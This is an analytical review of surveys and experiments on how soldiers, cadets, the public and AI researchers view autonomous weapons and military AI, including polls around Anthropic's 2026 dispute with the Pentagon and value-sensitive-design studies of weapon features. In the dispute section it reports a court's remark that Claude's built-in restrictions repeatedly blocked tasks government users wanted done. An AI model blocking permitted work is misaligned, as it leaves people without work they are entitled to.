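*US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) reports a second experiment at the two colleges that same month. This time Lushenko varied only whether the AI made battlefield or strategic decisions and whether a human or a machine oversaw it. A baseline group read a scenario without these details. All the officers rated their trust in the technology and their support for it from 1 to 5.

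The officers trusted AI least when it made strategic decisions under machine oversight. Trust was 18.8% lower and support 18.3% lower than in the baseline group. When a human oversaw the strategic decisions, trust was still 10.5% below the baseline, though this result was less statistically robust. The level of decision therefore seems to matter to officers.

Of the combinations tested, officers most supported AI that made battlefield decisions under machine oversight, but they trusted it significantly less than they supported it. Lushenko calls this mismatch "a serious problem" and suggests that officers may feel obliged to accept a kind of warfare they dislike because their services are already planning for it. They may also expect machines to find and hit targets faster than an enemy can.

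It can be reasonable to approve of a system without trusting it. Lushenko defines trust as the belief that a technology will reliably perform as expected. Suppose a commander must get her company across a minefield with a robot that misses one mine in ten. She does not trust the robot, but she would still send it ahead because otherwise a soldier would have to go first. She would be wrong only if she then marched her troops across as though it had found every mine.

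The size of the gap between trust and support is also hard to interpret. A 3 for trust and a 3 for support are answers to different questions, so a higher average for support does not by itself show that officers approve of things they distrust. The two ratings responded differently when Lushenko changed the scenario, which is more informative. A survey that measures only trust or only support would miss this difference.

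In the second experiment, officers who believed that other countries' adoption of AI forces the United States to follow were more trusting. But in the conjoint experiment, telling officers that China or Russia had the same system made no clear difference. Most officers probably assumed that already. Trust may also come before the belief about competition, if people who think the technology works worry more about falling behind.

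### Going to war beside a robot

In early 2019, researchers surveyed more than 800 cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy, which trains future officers. Galliott and Wyatt report how willing the cadets were to deploy in a team "involving robots to achieve a combat mission", for robots at each of four levels of autonomy.

Hardly anyone objected to a robot that a person fully controlled, and 6% were at all unwilling to deploy with one that performed some programmed functions by itself. But only 51.7% were willing or somewhat willing to deploy with a robot that could use force within a set area according to programmed decisions. Such a robot might count as an autonomous weapon, depending on whether a person chooses its targets.

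At the highest level, the robot decided on the use of force independently. The share unwilling to deploy alongside it was 42% in the navy, 48% in the army and 50% in the air force, or about 47% overall when weighted by group size. Galliott and Wyatt call this a "significant majority", but it is less than half. Only 13% were fully willing, so many of the others were unsure or had reservations.

In *Empirical Data on Attitudes Toward Autonomous Systems*, a chapter on the same survey, Galliott, Baggiarini and Rupka conclude that the cadets are open to working with autonomous systems under the right conditions. This is compatible with Galliott and Wyatt's less favourable-sounding conclusion, because most cadets would accept a robot that does some things by itself, but far fewer would accept one that decides when to kill.

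In the Ipsos poll of late 2018, 59% of Australians opposed using autonomous weapons in war. The cadets' 47% does not show that future officers are less opposed than the public, because being willing to deploy with a weapon is different from supporting its use. Soldiers rarely choose their equipment, so a cadet might think a weapon should not exist and still be willing to deploy with it. Another might be glad that his country has the weapon but not want to serve near it.

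### Danger and duty

Protecting troops was the main reason civilians gave for supporting autonomous weapons in Carpenter's survey. In her Good Authority article, Carpenter noted that active-duty respondents did not agree with this argument and were less likely to support the weapons than their families were. The sample included so few troops that this is only a hint, but it makes sense. Relatives probably imagine a robot going into danger instead of the soldier, while soldiers may imagine an armed robot behind them that might misidentify them.

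The Australian cadets' priorities fit this. When asked which risks mattered to their willingness to deploy with such systems, 86% rated targeting accuracy as important and 83% safety, compared with 59% for accountability. When asked about possible benefits, 83–89% rated reducing harm to Australian forces, to allies and to civilians as important, but fewer than 12% said the same about reducing harm to enemy fighters.

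Lushenko also cites a 2017 article by Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald, which found that American service members who coordinated drones with ground forces trusted crewed aircraft more than drones when troops on the ground were under fire. Those drones had human pilots, so autonomy was not the issue. The service members may have wanted a pilot who shared some of the danger. Drone operators disputed the findings, which suggests that people in the same military can see a weapon very differently depending on how they work with it.

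Personal danger explains less about the war-college officers' attitudes. Most of them are too senior to work near the weapon, and the number of civilian casualties affected their trust the most.

Professional identity is another possible explanation. Soldiers train to judge when killing is justified, so they may feel that an autonomous weapon takes over the most morally serious part of their work. openDemocracy quotes one active-duty respondent as writing, "Humans are the moral check on military actions." Another respondent, a veteran, worried that a machine would not notice that supposed enemy fighters were children. The Dutch defence staff's ratings for dignity also fit this explanation.

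The Australian cadets don't fit this explanation well. They were more likely to dismiss a conflict with their service's values as unimportant than any other risk on the list. They also cared little about robots replacing people in military jobs. Galliott and Wyatt found the cadets' lack of concern about values and psychological harm worrying and recommended more ethics training. Perhaps professional identity matters more to people who have had to make decisions about lethal force, which very few cadets have. A survey could test this by comparing combat veterans with soldiers of the same age who had never deployed.

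### Does knowing about AI make soldiers more careful?

Soldiers may also differ from civilians because they know more about the technology. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested how people behave when a machine advises them. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries who were also 25 or younger and had attended university.

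Everyone saw pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide from the wings and tail whether each one belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds, they then saw a second opinion, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and they could change their answer. The experiment tested software that advises people, not autonomous weapons, but it matters for any weapon with a human in the loop, because a human who accepts whatever the machine recommends is a poor safeguard.

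In the easier rounds, where people could check the picture for themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of the rounds with AI advice, compared with 9.0% for the public. Counting only the rounds with wrong advice, the rates were about 8% and 18%. Cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when they read that their adviser had undergone extensive testing, while this made practically no difference for the public.

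The cadets knew more about AI than the public did and were more sceptical of its accuracy. Slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while among the public, agreement exceeded disagreement by 27 percentage points. But the cadets were also more excited about AI and more convinced that it has many benefits.

However, knowledge of AI does not seem to explain why cadets resisted bad advice. When Kahn and colleagues accounted for people's background in AI, being a cadet still predicted who followed wrong advice, but the background itself did not. Something else about West Point may be responsible, such as its military training or the kind of student it admits. Cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right compared with 52% for the public. Guessing would have got about 50%. The analysis accounted for practice scores too,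 but five rounds are only a rough measure of skill.

The timing is also a problem. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time far more people had used AI and seen it make mistakes. Kahn and colleagues argue that the average person's understanding had probably not changed much, but that seems optimistic for university-educated people under 26.

They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that the cadets were no better at accepting good advice. This result is probably an artefact of how they counted, because they treated anyone who kept their first answer after correct advice as having rejected it. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, with AI advice in about four out of nine, which makes roughly 520 rounds with advice. The analysis includes 516, so it must cover nearly all of them, including those in which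 the cadet was already right and the AI agreed. Those cadets had no reason to change their answer, so keeping it did not show distrust of AI.

Knowledge may affect trust in military AI differently among senior officers. In Lushenko's second experiment, officers with more education trusted it less. He suggests that specialised knowledge makes people more aware of AI's limits. But general education differs from knowledge of AI, and he could not assign education at random.

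### Cadets and their future commanders

In November 2023, Lushenko repeated his conjoint experiment with nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, a programme that trains officers at American universities. The cadets trusted the AI systems more than the war-college officers did. They were also more willing to work with a less accurate system, especially if it contributed a lot to the mission.

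Cadets and colonels differ in rank, age and experience, and any of these could explain this result. Someone who has seen equipment fail in combat may demand more from it. Someone who will have to explain a mistaken strike to an investigator may also demand more, however much combat they have seen. But age alone may explain the difference, since younger civilians in the 2020 Ipsos poll were also less opposed to autonomous weapons than older ones.

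To separate these causes, researchers would need to include people such as sergeants in their forties, who are the same age as many colonels but have a much lower rank. Lushenko's samples contain only officers and officer trainees.

Sex is less likely to explain why some military groups are wary of autonomous weapons. Military samples are mostly men, and in the 2017 Ipsos poll American men supported these weapons much more than women did. If anything, this should make military samples look keener than civilian ones.

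### Is there a military view?

The studies of military personnel asked about quite different things, and only some of them put the same question to civilians.

| Who answered | What they judged | Did civilians get the same question? |
|---|---|---|
| American troops and veterans (Carpenter) | The trend towards using autonomous weapons | Yes |
| Dutch defence staff (Verdiesen and colleagues) | A drone strike that killed five children | Yes |
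| Australian cadets (Galliott and Wyatt) | Deploying in a team with robots | No |
| War-college officers (Lushenko) | Trust in AI systems, many of them not weapons | No |
| West Point cadets (Kahn and colleagues) | Advice about whether an aircraft was hostile | Yes, but three years earlier |

Soldiers can give different answers to different questions about AI-controlled lethal force without contradicting themselves, so averaging those answers would not show a single military opinion.

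In the two studies that asked both soldiers and civilians about autonomous weapons, the military respondents were at least as wary as the civilians, so the evidence doesn't support the assumption that soldiers are naturally enthusiastic about these weapons. The claim that soldiers are the strongest opponents relies mostly on the few active-duty troops in Carpenter's survey. A campaigner who quotes the 73% should mention how small that group must have been.

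The most consistent result is that soldiers, like civilians, become less favourable when a machine takes over decisions that a person could have made. This was true of Dutch defence staff, Australian cadets and American officers. According to Lushenko, a 2025 study by Miron and colleagues found that senior British officers consider much the same factors as the Americans. But these countries are all wealthy and have close military ties to one another. Soldiers in Ukraine, Russia or Israel, who have more experience of autonomous weapons or AI that recommends targets, might answer differently.

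Surveys also largely leave out ordinary soldiers, even though they would often be closest to the weapon. Galliott and Wyatt want researchers to survey sergeants and other experienced enlisted soldiers next, because junior officers rely on their advice in combat. They warn that a platoon that does not trust a robot will probably ignore it or leave it behind, regardless of official doctrine.

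## American polls of 2025 and 2026 on rival states, AI companies and human approval

In 2025 and 2026, American pollsters asked whether people like autonomous weapons, what the country should do if others build them, and whether an AI company may refuse to help. Campaigners and defence officials can each find a majority that supports their position, and these majorities often include the same people.

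### If other countries build them first

In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit that works on AI and national security, surveyed 3,128 American adults. Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that 48% opposed the United States developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons for conflicts with other countries, while 39% supported it. When Gallup asked people to consider other nations developing these weapons first, 53% supported American development and 32% opposed it.

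The 48% and 39% almost exactly match Horowitz's 2015 baseline, though this may be partly coincidence because his sample and wording were different. Still, the comparison provides no evidence that ten years of progress in AI made Americans much more or less willing to develop autonomous weapons.

According to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*, strong support for developing the weapons rose by 13 points to 25% if other countries developed them first. The share who "somewhat" supported development hardly changed, going from 27% to 28%. Some opponents probably became mild supporters while some mild supporters became strong ones. Axios put China in its headline, but Gallup asked about other nations in general. Naming China might have changed the answers more.

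If the same people answered both questions, the second may also have suggested to them that they should reconsider. A survey experiment avoids this problem. *AI on the Battlefield?*, by DiGiuseppe and colleagues, reports one from a survey of 2,500 Americans. Telling respondents that rivals or allies were already developing lethal autonomous weapons increased support for such weapons. The paper concludes that security concerns can override opposition to weapons that many people consider taboo.

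The effect of news about allies complicates that conclusion. A British autonomous weapon does not threaten Americans, so fear of attack cannot directly explain why hearing about one would make them more favourable to such weapons. Perhaps the news makes the weapons seem normal or inevitable, or people assume the allies have spotted a threat.

DiGiuseppe and colleagues also found that competition from other countries did not affect support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. Anna, the invented respondent, holds the same two views. Gallup's 53% is therefore poor evidence that Americans would reject a treaty.

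Anderson, Shaw and Classen (2025), in *National Defense Survey*, report a smaller shift of the same kind. They polled 2,507 adults that autumn for the Ronald Reagan Presidential Foundation. When asked about further integrating AI into military systems, 27% called it a good idea, 24% called it a bad idea and 47% said it was too soon to say. Support rose to 38% after respondents read that military experts think it could give the country an advantage over China.

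The pollsters then told respondents that American policy already has safeguards, including human authority over AI systems in lethal situations. Opinions did not change, which is surprising because in other polls a few months later about three quarters of Americans wanted a human to approve lethal force. Some people may not have believed the reassurance, and others may have already assumed that humans were in charge. The question also covered military AI in general, much of which is not used to fire weapons.

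### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In July 2025, the Pentagon made deals with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI to develop military uses of their AI models. Anthropic's contract barred using its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. As the Brennan Center points out, the Pentagon's directive does not ban autonomous weapons, so the new term could have allowed what Anthropic's contract prohibited.

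Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its chronology from a court opinion. On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the new term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days. President Trump also told all federal agencies to stop using it. According to Fortune's *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for 'arrogance,' and that's illegal* (2026), OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's action against Anthropic.

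Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results under different laws. On 27 August, District Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising it. The Pentagon could still stop buying Claude, but it could not forbid its contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold Claude's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain under a 2018 procurement law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority thought the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term, not Anthropic's opinions. The judges also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once blocked tasks government users wanted done.

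Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to reconsider. Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Five polls in four weeks

Most of the polling took place in the first month of the dispute. Morning Consult ran a survey for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank, the day before Anthropic's refusal, and ITIF published the results in *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). In March, Morning Consult ran the *National Tracking Poll* (2026) for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants safeguards on AI.

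Three other polls that month had no advocacy group behind them. They appear in YouGov's *Many Americans think AI companies should be able to limit how US military uses tools* (2026), Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) and Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The table shortens the questions.

| Poll and dates in 2026 | Sample | Paid for by | Question | Answers |
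|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF, 25 February | 1,976 adults, online | ITIF | Should a human always make the final decision before any use of lethal force? | 79% yes |
| ITIF, same poll | Same people | ITIF | What should the country do about AI-controlled weapons? | 21% develop and deploy, 49% research only, 13% not even research |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, 6–8 March | 2,200 adults | The group itself | Should military policy require a human operator to approve lethal force before an AI system can kill? | 73% yes, 13% no |
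| YouGov, 6–9 March | American adults | The Economist and YouGov | Should AI companies be able to restrict military use, or should the military use the tools any way it wants? | 44% companies, 25% military |
| Change Research, 8–12 March | 1,541 registered voters, online | No outside sponsor named | What if a company does not want the military to use its AI for certain purposes? | 42% company decides, 23% compromise, 17% military may use it anyway |
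| Quinnipiac University, 19–23 March | 1,397 adults, by phone | The university | Do you support the military using AI to select targets? | 36% support, 51% oppose |

ITIF reports that 56% of respondents had heard "not much" or "nothing at all" about the dispute, and only 12% had heard a lot. Many answers about the company's rights were therefore probably first reactions to the pollster's description. That matters less for questions about human approval, which people can answer without having followed the news.

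### The research-only answer

Gallup made people choose between supporting and opposing development. ITIF also let them choose research without deployment, and almost half did. Some of them would have counted as supporters in Gallup's poll, but others might have opposed development because it usually leads to use.

ITIF's three answers could support opposite headlines: 70% favour research, including those who would deploy the weapons, and 62% oppose deployment, including those who reject even research. Both figures are correct because the research-only group belongs in each, but a report that gives only one of them is misleading.

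The same survey also asked people whether they agreed that the country should research and develop AI-controlled weapons to understand them and defend against enemies who might use them. Overall, 71% agreed, including 72% of Democrats. But the statement gave two reasons to agree and none to disagree, and included a reassurance that the country could still choose not to deploy the weapons, so the result measures how acceptable development is under favourable conditions.

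### What "human approval" asks for

Americans for Responsible Innovation asked several questions that set quite different standards for human control. Three quarters of respondents agreed that decisions about lethal force "should involve meaningful human judgment" and not be left entirely to AI. That position is compatible with the Pentagon's 2023 directive, which required human judgment but still allowed autonomous weapons.

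Requiring an operator to approve lethal force would keep a human in the loop, which American policy does not require. The 73% result for that question is therefore better evidence of public support for restricting autonomous weapons than the 75% result for meaningful judgment, though most respondents may not have noticed the difference between the two standards.

The group also asked whether AI weapons should "ever be allowed to decide on their own" to kill. Only 57% rejected this and 29% accepted it. Some people may support human approval as a rule but allow exceptions, such as a ship's gun that has seconds to stop a missile. A mistake in the questionnaire may also have affected the result. The question needed a yes or no answer, but the options ran from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", so someone who agreed that humans should decide could easily have chosen an "agree" option by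 mistake.

In ITIF's poll, 81% of Republicans said a human should always make the final decision, and 35% wanted to develop and deploy "AI-controlled weapons". These add up to 116%, so at least 16% of Republicans, nearly half of those who supported deployment, must have given both answers. They probably took "AI-controlled" more loosely, to mean a weapon that uses AI but needs a person's approval.

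A similar calculation applies to Gallup's 53% and the 73% who wanted an operator's approval. If neither opinion changed between the polls, at least 26% of Americans would both support developing autonomous weapons when others do so first and require a human to approve each use of lethal force. They might want the weapons as a deterrent, or might not realise that a weapon that needs this approval is no longer autonomous.

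People also want human involvement in decisions that have nothing to do with killing. When Quinnipiac University asked people to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than humans at reading medical scans, 81% still wanted a human and AI together, and only 3% wanted AI alone. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without supervision on matters such as hiring, loans or parole. The 73% and 79% therefore do not measure a special moral objection to machines that kill, though a general preference for human involvement can still be sincere.

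These questions also mentioned no drawback to human approval. A real requirement might slow a weapon down, or make it useless when an enemy jams the radio link to its operator. In Rosendorf and colleagues' experiment, only about a third of respondents still chose the human-controlled drone when it was more dangerous to civilians. To learn how firmly Americans support human approval, pollsters would have to include a drawback in the question.

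In ITIF's survey, 75% agreed that AI is "not yet reliable enough" for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight, an objection that better technology could remove. Others may have had doubts that greater accuracy would not resolve. In a July YouGov poll, 73% did not trust AI to make ethical decisions and 11% did.

### Target selection and age

A question about "selecting targets" covers systems like Maven, which recommend targets for people to approve. Quinnipiac University found 51% against this use and 36% for it. On a similar question in August 2025, reported in Our Today's *Americans fear AI permanently displacing workers, Reuters/Ipsos poll finds*, 48% said the government should never use AI to determine the target of a strike, 24% would allow it and 28% were unsure. Opposition was about the same in both polls, but support was 12 points lower in the earlier one. Opinion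 may have shifted, and Quinnipiac's live interviewers may also have made respondents less willing to say they were unsure.

Age made a large difference in Quinnipiac's poll. Among the youngest adults, born from 1997 to 2008, 69% opposed AI target selection and 24% supported it. Americans born before 1946 supported it by 47% to 32%. Gallup also found younger adults less supportive of AI-enabled weapons. In Ipsos' international poll of 2020, by contrast, younger people were less opposed to autonomous weapons than older people.

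In YouGov's July poll, 22% of adults under 30 trusted AI to make ethical decisions, twice the share of adults overall, so a lower opinion of AI's ethics does not seem to explain young Americans' objections to AI-controlled lethal force. Distrust of the military or of the government running it might explain more. A pollster could test this by varying which country has the AI weapon in the question.

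### Parties and named opponents

Democrats and Republicans agree completely on one of these questions and hardly at all on another.

| Position | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| A human should always make the final decision (ITIF) | 81% | 81% |
| Companies may ban uses such as domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons (ITIF) | 58% | 43% |
| The country should develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons (ITIF) | 16% | 35% |
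| Companies may restrict military use of their AI (YouGov) | 64% | 24% |
| Anthropic is right, rather than Hegseth (Change Research) | 78% | 14% |

The gap was widest when Change Research named Hegseth, a member of a Republican administration. Many respondents probably answered partly according to which side they supported. But the surveys also differ in dates and samples. ITIF's poll came before Anthropic's refusal, and Trump had turned against the company by the March polls, which may have changed some Republicans' minds regardless of how the questions were worded.

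In Change Research's poll, 47% sided with Anthropic and 31% with Hegseth. Republicans sided with Hegseth by 62% to 14%, which contradicts Change Research's statement that support for Anthropic "holds across party lines". Independents favoured Anthropic by 60% to 17%, and voters from military families by 44% to 35%. The description of the dispute may have helped the company a little. Change Research told respondents that Anthropic's rules were there "to prevent misuse", whereas Hegseth thought companies must support national defence "without conditions".

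ITIF also asked about companies' rights in two ways. Two thirds of respondents said technology companies have a responsibility to limit how customers use their products, even if the government disagrees. When the alternative was giving the military full access for national security, 53% said companies should be allowed to impose such limits, 14 points fewer than on the first question, and 29% preferred full access.

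People can support a company's right to refuse without trusting the company. When ITIF asked respondents whom they trusted most on decisions about AI, the most common choice was an independent scientific or ethics board, at 22%, while AI companies and the military each got 14%. In Change Research's poll, some respondents wanted Congress to decide. Others, mostly Trump voters, thought a company that takes government money should not set conditions. These people disagree about who should make the decision, but they might all have the same opinion of autonomous weapons.

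### Two uses in one question

Because Anthropic refused to allow either autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, pollsters often asked about both at once. Americans for Responsible Innovation asked whether the military should have safeguards to prevent both uses, and 66% said yes. A respondent who opposed surveillance but supported autonomous weapons could not express both views in one answer.

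Suppose 40% of people object to both uses, 25% only to surveillance, 10% only to autonomous weapons, and 25% to neither. If everyone with at least one objection says yes to the safeguards, support is 75%. If only people who object to both uses say yes, support is 40%. In either case, 50% would say they oppose the weapons if asked about them separately.

Combining the two uses in one question probably did not change the overall majority much in this poll, because most respondents also opposed each use on its own. They rejected continuous government tracking of Americans by 62% to 24%, and autonomous killing by 57% to 29%. However, the combined question does not show how many people objected only to surveillance. Quinnipiac asked about each use separately and found opposition to AI target selection but a nearly even split on military surveillance "for security purposes", with 45% in favour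 and 44% against. Its question did not say that the military would be watching Americans, which may explain why surveillance drew more support in that poll.

Another bundled question was what the government should do if a company refuses to allow either use. The options were to negotiate (41%), force the company to allow the uses (12%) or ban it from doing business in the United States (16%). They did not include respecting the refusal or buying from another company, although 42% of Change Research's respondents wanted the company to decide. The missing options may be partly why 31% said they were not sure, far more than on any other question in the poll.

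ITIF's finding that 53% supported companies' rights has the same weakness, because the question mentioned both domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. These results are reasonable evidence of opinion on the dispute, which involved both uses, but weak evidence of opinion on autonomous weapons alone.

### What the sponsors chose to ask

Americans for Responsible Innovation had taken a side in the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Its press release, *New Poll* (Rocco 2026), mentions that the group's president and a vice president had signed a letter calling on Congress to investigate the Pentagon's treatment of the company. In a memo published by ITIF, Morning Consult wrote of "threats and ultimatums" against Anthropic, although respondents would not have seen that phrase.

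The sponsors' interests do not make the results false. Both groups hired a professional pollster and published their margins of error, and the advocacy group published its exact questions. The two surveys also found similar majorities for human approval. The sponsors' interests are more apparent in what they left out. None of the advocacy group's questions mentioned a rival country or any advantage of autonomous weapons. The Reagan Foundation's pollsters told people about a possible advantage over China and about existing safeguards, but not about the risk of killing the wrong people.

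ITIF's poll covered more of the arguments than either of the other two polls. Among Republicans, 48% said the country must develop AI-controlled weapons to stay ahead of its adversaries, while 34% said such weapons should be banned as too dangerous and unethical. A survey that asks several competing questions is more informative than a single impressive number, regardless of who paid for it.

### What AI researchers said

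AI researchers were more opposed to autonomous weapons in 2019 than the American public has been in most polls. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 researchers with papers at two leading AI conferences. Each rated two of three military applications, saying whether they would support or oppose other researchers in their country working on them.

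Of the researchers surveyed, 58% strongly opposed lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 20% for surveillance tools and 6% for military logistics. On a scale from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support), the averages were −1.3 for the weapons, −0.3 for surveillance and 0.5 for logistics. Like respondents in Jungherr and colleagues' nine-country survey, the researchers distinguished sharply between lethal and non-lethal uses.

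Zhang and colleagues then asked the opponents what they would do if their own organisation decided to work on autonomous weapons. Three quarters said they would avoid the project, and 42% said they would resign or threaten to. That 42% is 31% of all the researchers surveyed, which implies that about 74% opposed the work at least somewhat. The number who would actually leave is probably much smaller, because it is easier to threaten to resign, or to say so in a survey, than to do it.

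Arguments about a foreign threat might also persuade researchers less than they persuade the public. Researchers rated the importance of managing the risks of US–China competition over AI at 1.8 out of 3, while the American public rated it at 2.5. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, though, that the researchers may have taken the competition seriously but doubted that companies and governments could manage it. Researchers working in the United States also trusted the American military much less than the public did, rating it 0.73 out of 3 compared with the public's 1.56.

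Only 17% of the researchers the team contacted took part. Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work at universities, where they were less likely to face a military contract. The survey records opinion in 2019, before ChatGPT and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so it is not a guide to opinion now.

In 2018, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven after about 3,000 employees signed a petition, and 59% of the researchers in the survey supported that decision. But by July 2025, Google was one of the four companies with new Pentagon deals. This does not show that its researchers had changed their minds, since opponents may have left or lost the argument, and a deal for military AI need not include autonomous weapons.

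Anthropic's refusal was the company's decision, so it is no better as a measure of staff opinion. A new survey would have to question researchers at all four companies anonymously and ask separately about weapons with and without a human in the loop. Otherwise it would be as hard to interpret as some of the public polls.

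## Studies that ask people to choose a weapon's design features

Two studies apply value sensitive design, a way of building moral concerns into a product while engineers can still change it. In a 2023 Australian survey, participants designed two autonomous weapons on a fixed budget, so whatever they spent on human control was no longer available for sensors or batteries. Respondents faced no such trade-off when American pollsters asked in 2026 whether a person should approve each use of lethal force. In the other study, two small panels of experts argued about what an armed drone should do when it detects people aiming weapons at soldiers.

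### Turning a value into a requirement

Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn developed value sensitive design for computer systems in the early 1990s. Boshuijzen-van Burken (2023) explains how designers could apply it to weapons. They identify the values at stake, study what the affected people think of them, and look for technical features that support them. Designers go back and forth between these tasks because a feature that seems good at first may harm someone they had overlooked.

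A product can affect many people who never use it. Her example is the electric car (UNSW, 2023). A silent car suits its driver but endangers pedestrians and cyclists, especially blind people, so some countries now require electric cars to make an artificial sound. Gun safeties raise a similar problem. On some rifles the user must move a lever before firing, while some pistols have the safety built into the trigger, which is faster. Both designs protect the user and bystanders from accidental shots, but the faster one gives the person being aimed at less time before the shot.

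A value such as human control is too vague to build, so designers turn it into a rule and then into a requirement. Suppose a submarine finds and blows up sea mines. One possible rule is that a person decides whenever it is unclear whether an object is a mine. The requirement has to define "unclear", for example as an estimated probability below 99% that the object is a mine. Engineers can build and test that, but they need a reliable way to estimate the probability, communications with a person that work at sea, and a decision about what happens when nobody answers. Another team could start from the same value and require permission for every mine, so agreeing on a value does not settle the design.

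Boshuijzen-van Burken also discusses Jacobs and Huldtgren's objection that value sensitive design gives designers no way to distinguish moral values from mere preferences. If most people want something that badly harms a minority, the method alone gives designers no reason to refuse. Wyatt and Galliott (2021), in *An Empirical Examination of the Impact of Cross-Cultural Perspectives on Value Sensitive Design*, object that people who use the method tend to assume values are the same everywhere. They add that soldiers and civilians may need different designs. A civilian self-driving car should brake or swerve for an unexpected pedestrian, but an army might want its vehicle to push past parked cars at speed, in case the obstacle is part of an ambush.

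### Who wrote the Australian menu

The Australian researchers used a form of budgeted choice called participatory value evaluation, which comes from economics. Earlier, 30,000 Dutch people had used it to advise their government on relaxing the COVID-19 lockdown. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Spruit and colleagues (2023) describe how they adapted it to weapons in *Value Sensitive Design Meets Participatory Value Evaluation for Autonomous Systems in Defence*.

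The researchers first interviewed seven people from industry, academia and non-governmental organisations. Then 17 people, including engineers, lawyers and ethicists, met online for two hours, using fruit and animal pseudonyms so that nobody would defer to rank. The group listed 51 values and suggested ways to build some of them into particular machines. For a drone that drops bombs, one value was control, and one suggestion was that the drone should "ping a human before engaging". This became a survey feature called "human-assisted decision making". The researchers set a cost for each feature and asked experts whether the costs were reasonable.

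The group had also designed a drone that plants trees. The researchers left it out of the survey, but they offered a clasp for spreading seeds as an extra for the bomber, presumably taken from the tree-planting design.

The study excluded serving members of the Australian Defence Force and people outside Australia because getting ethics approval to include them would have taken too long. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues acknowledge that this left out important groups. People in foreign countries where the drone might one day be used therefore had no say in its design. The Australian government funded the work through a defence research centre.

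### A submarine that clears mines

Between 13 March and 22 May 2023, 1,980 Australians from an online panel completed the survey. The researchers weighted the answers by age, gender and education. The budget covered at most about a quarter of the options. A meter turned red when people overspent, and they could not submit their design until they had cut something.

Participants first chose improvements to an autonomous submarine that could detonate a mine without human approval if it was 99% sure. The ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons also covers the mines it attacks. Participants used four sliders, each with four positions, to add human control, sonar sensors, batteries, or parts made in Australia and allied countries. The table gives the results for three of the sliders.

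| What people could increase | No increase | One step | Two or three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | 31% | 61% | 7% |
| Sonar sensors | 22% | 56% | 22% |
| Parts from Australia and its allies | 24% | 51% | 25% |

About two thirds of participants increased human control, fewer than increased any other value, and nearly all of them stopped after one step. At that setting, the submarine needs human approval to blow up objects it identifies with less than 99% confidence, but blows up the others by itself. So 92% of participants designed a submarine that could attack without approval, and only 7% required human approval for every mine.

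Many people who bought sensors or batteries wrote that a submarine that finds mines reliably needs little supervision. Others thought a mistake deep under water would probably hurt nobody. People who bought more human control often distrusted AI or feared hackers, and a few mentioned *The Terminator*. The demand for Australian parts had little to do with autonomy. People mentioned jobs, Australia's remoteness, and the fear that a friendly country "might be tomorrow's enemy".

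The researchers used a statistical method to group participants who made similar choices. The largest group, 69% of participants, increased all four values somewhat. Another 15% spent heavily on batteries and almost nothing on human control, while 8% did roughly the opposite. The remaining 9% changed almost nothing, perhaps because they had trouble with the sliders or did not take the survey seriously.

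### A drone that drops bombs

The second weapon was a drone that found and struck targets by itself and had hit the intended target in 98% of cases. Participants either bought a feature or did not, instead of using sliders as before.

| Feature | Share who bought it |
|---|---|
| Video recordings of bombings | 40% |
| Emergency communication system | 39% |
| Extra battery power | 32% |
| Human-assisted decision making | 28% |
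| Limits on where the drone can operate | 26% |
| Clasp for spreading seeds | 18% |
| Ability to work in a swarm | 10% |

Participants could not buy every feature they wanted, so the 72% who did not buy human control were not necessarily against it. The shares add up to 193%, so the average participant bought about two of the seven features. If people had picked two at random, each feature would have got about 28%, which is the share human control got. Human control was therefore about as popular as the average feature.

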